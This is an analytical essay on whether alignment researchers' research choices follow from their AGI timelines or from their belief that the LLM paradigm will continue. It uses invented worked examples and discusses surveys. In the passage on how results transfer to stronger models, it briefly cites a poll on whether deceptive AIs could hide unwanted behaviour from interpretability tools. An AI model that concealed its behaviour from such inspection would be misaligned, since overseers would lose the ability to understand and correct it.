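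Alexander also disagrees with Byrnes about what the change would look like. If LLMs stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and progress then to resume from where it stopped at about the same speed. So he thinks extending the trend in LLMs may forecast AGI correctly even if AGI isn't an LLM. But the new AI could continue the trend in ability and still work very differently inside. His argument is therefore more useful for predicting when AGI will arrive than for predicting which safety results will still apply.

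### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain why a powerful algorithm could remain undiscovered. No one had proved it despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame, and he was not sure that billions of dollars would have led to a proof either. He added that a proof might still be simple, since many proofs look elegant once found.

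On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

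The example still supports Byrnes's original point, because mathematicians failed to solve the problem for 167 years despite the rewards. It no longer suggests that such a problem will stay unsolved for decades more. If the missing algorithm is difficult in a similar way, LLMs may help someone find it sooner than Byrnes expects. The danger he foresees would then come earlier, leaving less time for the work he thinks has to be done first.

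The proof also counts against his view of LLMs as ordinary research tools, since search engines don't make crucial suggestions in proofs. METR's estimate that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic is more direct evidence, and suggests that LLMs could play a large part in finding the kind of AI that replaces them.

The proof does not support Byrnes's idea that a hard problem may have an elegant answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone may still find a shorter proof.

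However, the proof doesn't show that LLMs can do what Byrnes says they never will. A person guided the work, and the question was precisely stated. Byrnes thinks LLMs do best when they can imitate human ideas and train on answers that a computer can check, and number theory offers both. The search for a learning algorithm shares some of these advantages, since researchers can measure whether one program learns better than others. Even so, the models in Epoch AI's test fell far short of matching a training method that people had recently invented.

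In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes said he regretted using the word "plateau". He thinks LLMs could keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter, just as chess programs keep getting better but will never take over the world. His claim is therefore compatible with almost any success on a well-defined task, and he has admitted that he finds it tricky to turn into concrete predictions.

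A better test would be a long, open-ended project that an LLM ran without help, such as the billion-dollar company. The Kirgis study is closer to this than any proof, and its agent did badly. But OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at research tasks of a few hours. If they go on to improve as quickly at much longer tasks, Byrnes's position will be very hard to defend.

Byrnes had not changed his mind by 4 December, two weeks after the proof, when he published *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026). He writes there that the main danger he works on is the same as in 2019. He still attributes human intelligence to a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which he considers different from LLMs and more powerful. He copied this part of the review from the previous year's, with minor updates.

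### Many missing ideas or none

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also thinks LLMs lack something essential, but he expects AGI later than Byrnes does. In his 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, he argued that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. They differ largely because Byrnes expects one fairly simple algorithm to be enough, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many separate ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search. If people took eight years to find each idea and had to find them in sequence, five ideas would take forty years.

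Byrnes is especially interested in the ability to form concepts for oneself. He says a child largely works out what a chair is before learning the word for it. He thinks LLMs only acquire concepts that people have already formed.

Demski gave roughly even odds that AI capable of improving itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029, and he acknowledged that this estimate was unstable. His median was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talked to people with short timelines. But he did not think the weaknesses of LLMs were fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained transformers on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and more passes through the same data, these models reached the level of GPT-2. Demski took this as a sign that companies could overcome the need for huge amounts of data when they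 had to.

A member of the audience objected that LLMs would keep revealing new weaknesses as old ones were fixed, as in a game of whack-a-mole. Demski answered that people who make AI more capable can try again when they miss a problem, but alignment researchers can't, since the first problem they miss in a superintelligence could kill everyone. So although he expects AGI soon because faults are steadily being fixed, fixing them this way would not be enough to make it safe. Someone who believes in both short timelines and paradigm continuity therefore still has a reason to want more general theory.

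The two men's research also differs in how long it needs. Tsvi thinks people who work on existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. He has worked on using genetics to make future people more intelligent, so that they can solve problems such as alignment. The children would need about two decades to grow up, so the plan could be valuable if AGI comes in 2060 but is useless if it comes in 2030. Demski is best known for theory. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Scott Garrabrant asked how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. They wrote it years before the dialogue, so it is only weak evidence of what he thinks a 2029 date calls for.

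## How the ranking changes when only one belief holds

Byrnes and Cotra both thought transformative AI might well be two decades away, yet Cotra recommended experiments on language models and Byrnes only skims most papers about them. What they expect to happen to the paradigm explains this better than their dates do. The other main cases show a similar but less tidy pattern:

| Author | Expected date | Expected paradigm | Favoured work |
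|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 | None given; in 2021, even odds within 40 years | More than a 10% chance that AGI is prosaic | Mainly theory about systems that learn |
| Cotra, 2021 | Around 2050 | Same | Experiments on present models |
| Wentworth, 2022 | 10–15 years away | Open; wants results that survive a change | General theory |
| Hobbhahn, 2025 | 2027 | Same, including the transformer | Quick safety measures for present models |
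| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Possibly before 2030, possibly much later | Same, broadly defined | Quick safety measures for present models |
| Byrnes, 2025 | 5–25 years away | New | Safety for brain-like AGI |

The people who recommend work on present models have timelines ranging from 2027 to about 2050, but they all expect the current paradigm to continue. Wentworth's and Byrnes's timelines fall within that range, but neither relies on the paradigm continuing or prioritizes work on present models.

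Believing in paradigm continuity evidently doesn't commit a researcher to experiments. Christiano aimed his research at AI built by present methods but mostly did theory. Demski is also best known for theory, despite his short timeline and his confidence in present methods.

A handful of authors can't prove that the paradigm is what matters. They appear here because they combine the two beliefs in different ways, so they are not a fair sample of the field. None of them clearly expects both a near date and a new paradigm, the combination that would best show the effect of a near date by itself. They also wrote in different years, so Christiano in 2016 and Hobbhahn in 2025 might have disagreed about experiments even if they had shared every belief about AGI. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), said that empirical research "looked way less good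 three, four years ago" because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Researchers' work can also influence their beliefs, since someone who spends years on language models may come to expect a lot from them.

### Three kinds of research in four scenarios

A worked example can fill in the missing combination. It compares present-model work with general theory and with safety research for one specific new architecture, such as the one Byrnes expects. "Near" means that AGI is about five years away and "far" means about twenty-five. All the inputs are invented:

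| Research | Chance of finishing, near | Chance of finishing, far | Transfer, same paradigm | Transfer, new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-model work | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| General theory | 5% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Safety for a specific new architecture | 20% | 50% | 5% | 60% |

Short experiments usually finish, while theory gains the most from extra time and transfers equally well to any kind of AI. The example assumes that developers build the architecture that the researchers chose if the paradigm changes.

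If leverage is equal in every scenario and all finished results are worth the same, the value formula reduces to the chance of finishing multiplied by transfer:

| Scenario | Present-model work | General theory | Specific new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near date, same paradigm | **0.48** | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far date, same paradigm | **0.64** | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| Near date, new paradigm | **0.12** | 0.03 | **0.12** |
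| Far date, new paradigm | 0.16 | 0.18 | **0.30** |

If the paradigm continues, research on current models ranks first at either date. Its score is higher at the later date because more of the experiments finish. Theory rises from a sixteenth of that score at the earlier date to more than a quarter at the later one, but remains far behind.

If the paradigm doesn't continue, the ranking depends much more on when AGI arrives. If AGI is near, work on present models beats theory by four to one, but only because theory would almost certainly be late. Present-model work would still be ahead if slightly more than 5% of its results transferred. If AGI is far away, more than 22.5% would have to transfer, so at the assumed 20% it falls just behind theory. Even if AGI is near, present-model work only ties with research on the right new architecture.

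Short timelines alone are therefore a good reason to avoid slow theory, but a much weaker reason to choose experiments on language models. Christiano's tenfold weight on early AGI would not change any of these rankings, because it multiplies every score at the near date by the same amount.

### Separating the date from the paradigm

In practice, moving AGI further away also makes a new paradigm more likely. Suppose that continuity has an 80% chance if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it is far. The middle column below changes the date and leaves continuity at 80%, which isolates the direct effect of having more time:

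| | Near, 80% continuity | Far, 80% continuity | Far, 40% continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-model work | 0.408 | 0.544 | 0.352 |
| General theory | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Specific new architecture | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.190 |
| Present-model work divided by its best rival | 12.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Present-model work minus its best rival | 0.376 | 0.364 | 0.162 |

The ratio falls from 12.8 to 3.0 when only the date changes, and then to 1.9 when continuity also becomes less likely. The difference hardly changes with the date, but drops by more than half once continuity becomes less likely.

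The result for the difference holds whichever belief changes first, but the result for the ratio depends on the order. If continuity drops to 40% while AGI is still near, the ratio falls from 12.8 to 3.5, and moving AGI to the later date then lowers it only to 1.9. The order matters because the best rival changes from one column to the next. In a comparison with general theory alone, the later date divides the ratio by 4.5 and the lower chance of continuity divides it by about 1.5, in either order.

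Present-model work comes first in all three columns, so someone who is equally good at every kind of research doesn't need either measure. The ratio matters to people who are much better at one kind. A mathematician who gets five times as much done in theory as in experiments should still run experiments if AGI is near, because experiments then score 13.6 times as much as theory. If only the date changes, so that AGI is far away but continuity is still 80% likely, experiments score only three times as much and the mathematician should choose theory.

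The ratio is also useful to a funder who supports several kinds of work, each with diminishing returns. If the value of extra money in an area is inversely proportional to what the area already receives, the best shares of the budget are proportional to the scores. Present-model work would get 87% of the money in the first column, 68% in the second and 49% in the third. A later date would shift a substantial part of the budget without changing which area ranks first, and a less certain paradigm would shift about as much again.

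The difference is more useful for a choice that involves a fixed loss, such as whether to retrain. Suppose that moving into present-model work sets a researcher back by the equivalent of 0.25 usable results, and that the researcher will complete one project afterwards. If continuity is 80% likely, the move gains 0.376 or 0.364 usable results, depending on the date, so it is worthwhile in both cases. In the last column it gains only 0.162, which is less than the 0.25 lost.

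### Where the ranking reverses

The rankings follow from the inputs, so it is important to know how wrong the inputs can be before the order changes. Each column below changes one assumption until present-model work and general theory are equal:

| Scenario | Transfer of present-model work | Theory's chance of finishing | Worth of a finished theory compared with a finished experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
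| Near date, same paradigm | 5% (assumed 80%) | 80% (assumed 5%) | 16 times |
| Far date, same paradigm | 22.5% (assumed 80%) | Over 100% (assumed 30%) | 3.6 times |
| Near date, new paradigm | 5% (assumed 20%) | 20% (assumed 5%) | 4 times |
| Far date, new paradigm | 22.5% (assumed 20%) | 27% (assumed 30%) | 0.9 times |

If the paradigm continues, extra time alone can't make theory rank first. Even if the theory were certain to be finished, it would score 0.60, below the 0.64 for present-model work at the far date. Theory could rank first only if the experiments transferred much worse than assumed or a finished theory were worth more.

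If timelines are short but the paradigm changes, work on current models has a less secure lead over theory. Theory overtakes it once the chance of finishing the theory passes 20%. The earlier illustration of Nesov's idea used a 10% chance, so if automated researchers were twice as likely to finish the theory as in that example, short timelines would no longer favour experiments over theory.

The last column contains the assumption that Wentworth and Soares would be most likely to reject. If alignment depends on a conceptual breakthrough, a finished theory could easily be worth more than sixteen finished experiments. Theory would then come first even for someone certain that AGI is near and that developers will build it with present methods. New evidence about timelines or architectures wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what kind of problem alignment is.

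General theory doesn't come first in any of the four scenarios with the original inputs. At the far date with a new paradigm, it ranks below research on a specific architecture, but only because the example assumes that the researchers picked the right one. If their choice instead has a 50% chance of being right, and 5% of the work transfers if it is wrong, the score for architecture research falls from 0.30 to about 0.16, and theory moves into first place with 0.18. The researchers need to be at least 56% confident of their architecture, given that the paradigm changes, to do better than theory. Byrnes may be that confident about the algorithm in the cortex, but merely doubting that LLMs will reach AGI doesn't give someone a reason to bet on a particular replacement.

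Two people reasoned similarly in *Big Picture AI Safety*. They thought researchers should focus on the current paradigm regardless of how likely it is to produce human-level AI, because people can study LLMs now but can't study or prepare for an unknown successor. The author compared this to worrying about a truck speeding towards you, even though heart disease is more likely to kill you.

With the original inputs, work on current models ranks first if AGI is near, as long as there is any chance of continuity. If AGI is far away, that work competes with safety work for the new architecture and ranks first only if continuity is more than about 19% likely. That threshold assumes that someone can identify the new architecture in advance. If their choice has only a 50% chance of being right, the threshold falls to about 4%. The two interviewees' argument therefore works fairly well even if AGI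 is far away and the paradigm is unlikely to continue, as long as nobody can predict what will replace it.

### Results that stop working on stronger models

The example assumes that 80% of present-model results transfer if the paradigm continues, which includes the step from weak models to strong ones. That figure may be far too high. To test it, suppose that only a fraction *r* of those results survives the increase in ability, and that the other kinds of research lose nothing. Present-model work then stays first only if *r* is above:

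- 8% if AGI is near and continuity is 80% likely;
- 33% if AGI is far and continuity is 80% likely;
- 54% if AGI is far and continuity is 40% likely.

Someone with a short timeline would therefore still choose present-model work even if far less of it transferred to stronger models. If *r* were 10%, this work would score slightly higher at the near date than its best rival (0.041 against 0.032), but nobody should expect it to solve the problem. People with longer timelines have much more reason to check whether their results hold for stronger models, and more time to do so.

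There is little agreement about how large the loss will be. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on making AI compassionate, asked about one form of it in its 2026 opinion polls. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?*, 84% of voters on an online forum agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was much more evenly divided. One panel member expected AIs to be able to do this only if developers trained heavily against the tools or gave the AI a great deal of influence over training. The polls are poor evidence that the tools will fail, because anyone could vote on the forum and about half of the panel specialises in animals, digital minds or extreme suffering. But they show that many people who expect powerful AI to be a neural network doubt that present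 methods for inspecting neural networks will still work on it.

Someone could be certain of paradigm continuity, set *r* at 20%, and still conclude that theory is the better choice unless AGI is near.

### Experiments give feedback

Present-model work might also be attractive because researchers soon find out when they are wrong, but the chance of finishing already includes this advantage. Theory has only a 30% chance of finishing by the far date, and a shortage of time may not be the main reason, since theorists can spend years on an idea without any sign that it is leading nowhere.

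If theory had the same chance of finishing as present-model work, present-model work would be better only if more than 60% of it transferred, the figure for theory. Its expected transfer is 68% if continuity is 80% likely and 44% if continuity is 40% likely. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance of continuity, whatever the date. The case for present-model work therefore needs the argument from feedback or a short timeline only for someone who thinks continuity is less likely than that.

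The argument from feedback can also rest on theory's track record. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said in *Big Picture AI Safety* that past projects that relied only on theory had not worked well and that "the current ones will go the same way". He included Wentworth's programme among those unlikely to help. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses similar scepticism about Christiano's later theoretical work, arguing that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". If theory fails because deep learning advances empirically, its chance of finishing depends on the paradigm as well as the date, since a mathematical theory might do better with a kind of AI that people understood when they designed it. The example ignores this, so it may overstate theory's chances in the scenarios where deep learning continues.

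Hubinger said he changed his view because the models had become "much smarter", which makes good experiments easier to run. This reason requires no belief about when AGI will arrive and little confidence about what it will look like, although a result still has to transfer to be useful.

### Looking where the light is

Wentworth offers a less flattering explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He accuses most of the field of "streetlighting", a term from a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. On this view, researchers choose problems where they can make visible progress and avoid the ones that matter. They may adopt their beliefs about timelines and paradigms afterwards, to justify those choices.

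He illustrates this with two imaginary researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it really knows. She sees she has made no headway and leaves for AI policy. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AIs argue before a judge. He produces small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays. The field would gradually fill with people like Bob even if nobody deliberately chose easy problems.

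One commenter objected that this example treats theoretical problems with both methods as decisive. No theorem shows that either method must fail, and researchers who stop at the first serious obstacle may miss a combination that works in practice. Another commenter compared the charge to some language and vision experts' long-standing complaint that neural networks captured only surface patterns and missed the essence of language. Many academics took little interest in GPT-2, and at the time nobody could tell whether it was a step towards AGI or an amusement. Alignment research that looks superficial now could turn out as well as neural networks did.

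Someone defending the charge answered that one can tell the difference in advance by asking whether a result would still be useful after the rest of the problem had been solved and many other things had changed. This is close to asking how well the result transfers. The defender thought most prosaic alignment work, except interpretability, fails this test, and said that with about ten times as much time the field might be on track to handle the core problems. Interpretability relies heavily on experiments with existing models, so for at least one critic of prosaic alignment, a longer timeline would strengthen the case for some work on current models.

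The charge of streetlighting is partly about motives, and a bad motive doesn't make a result useless. In the worked example, easier work has an advantage because it is more likely to be finished. Choosing it is a mistake only if it transfers badly or is worth much less than the harder work it replaces.

The distribution of people and money offers some evidence for the charge. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual overview by Arb Research, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", adjusting models by training them on judgements of their output. Most of the AI industry funds it. Companies need their products to behave well whatever happens with AGI, so they would continue much of this work even if everyone involved stopped believing in both short timelines and continuity.

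The reviewers also try to state the assumptions that would make each line of research useful. For iterative alignment, they include the assumptions that LLMs "don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI" and that progress is generally smooth. The list is long but gives no date for AGI. This suggests that the usual argument for this work relies more on continuity than on urgency, although the list is the reviewers' summary and may not match what the 500 people think.

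The review lists far fewer results for research that assumes a break with the present:

| Line of research | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to see what they do | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 44 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions, the area Wentworth works on | 10 |
| Methods meant to survive a change in the computing substrate | 7 |
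| Brain-like AGI safety | 6 |

These counts are only a rough guide. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a member of one research group complained that its entry listed papers that did not exist. The reviewers also acknowledge that their list mostly captures work that people can already write a paper about, so slow theoretical work would look small there even if it were thriving. An experimenter can produce several papers in the time a theorist needs for one, so the numbers don't show how many people chose each kind of work.

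Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides some evidence against the charge that researchers who value feedback only work where progress is easy to see. The team largely dropped sparse autoencoders when they disappointed on practical tasks, though it could have continued with them if it had wanted only visible progress. This shows that such researchers will sometimes leave an area of visible progress when the feedback is bad, but it doesn't show that the team's new work reaches the hard part of alignment.

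### What surveys can say about the two beliefs

The best way to test these explanations would be to ask many alignment researchers when they expect AGI, how they think it will work, and which research they favour. One could then compare researchers who expect AGI at the same time but disagree about the paradigm, and those who agree about the paradigm but not the timing. No published survey appears to have done this.

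*Big Picture AI Safety* comes closest. Its author asked 17 experts about all three subjects between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the LLMs of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six in favour and two against. Testing models from the outside and governance research each had four in favour.

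The report doesn't compare individuals' answers across questions, but it names some of the people involved. Adam Gleave thought that companies might run out of training data before LLMs reached human level and would then need a system that learned more efficiently. He still recommended research on making AI systems resistant to attack. Ryan Greenblatt thought AI might need an architecture that could reason without words, but he wanted more tests of models' behaviour and of the measures meant to contain them. So people can doubt that LLMs will be enough and still favour work that uses them. But many of these methods would still be usable on another kind of neural network, so a change to one would be a much milder break than the one Byrnes predicts.

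Ajeya Cotra, also among the 17, did give time as a reason for preferring behavioural tests to interpretability. She thought the tests might provide up to 85% of what people need. Interpretability might provide more after some breakthroughs, but she said, "I don't think we necessarily have the time." Both are mainly work on current models, so, as with Hobbhahn's plan, timelines affected which experiments she favoured more than whether to experiment at all.

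Interviews with seventeen people can support few firm conclusions. The author chose them partly for diversity and seniority, changed the questions as the interviews went on, and could not interview anyone from MIRI, where support for general theory would have been strongest.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers, conducted in spring 2024. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, then about other prosaic approaches, and least enthusiastic about theory. A widespread belief in short timelines therefore can't explain that order.

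Short timelines could still be an influence, since people may plan for an early AGI without expecting one. The minority with short timelines could also have been much keener on evaluations than everyone else, and the overall results would hide this difference. Anyone can check for it in the anonymised data that Berg and colleagues released. But they report no question about whether AGI will come from the current paradigm, so the data probably can't separate the two beliefs.

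The respondents also wrongly thought that the community generally expected AGI within five years. Someone who assumes that colleagues choose experiments because of short timelines may therefore be attributing to them a belief that most didn't hold in 2024. The sample came almost entirely from LessWrong readers, and opinions about timelines may have changed a great deal since.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they allow "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious progress" in the short term, which is essentially the streetlighting charge. They didn't test this, and they have an interest in the claim because their company pursues neglected approaches that it says would mostly count as theory. But most respondents thought alignment research was not on track to succeed before AGI and that existing agendas covered the possible approaches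 poorly. Researchers can evidently prefer a kind of work without expecting it to be enough, and this is easier to understand if they choose work they can make progress on.

Other surveys leave out at least one part of the question. *Expert Survey* (2025) rates 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by importance and tractability. Those ratings could help distinguish valuable work from easy work, but they don't show whether experts consider an area important because they expect AGI in 2028 or because they expect neural networks to still be in use in 2050. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, including academics and people in industry, and mainly examines why they disagree about the danger. CaML's polls focus on the group's own interests, such as compassion and animal suffering.

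Even a survey that asked about dates, paradigms and research preferences would find only correlations, and few respondents would hold one of the two beliefs without the other. It would be more informative to ask researchers what they would work on if they learned that AGI would arrive in 2050 and be a neural network, and then if they learned that it would arrive in 2030 and not be one. They would still be guessing about their own behaviour, but their answers would cover the combination that almost nobody believes in.
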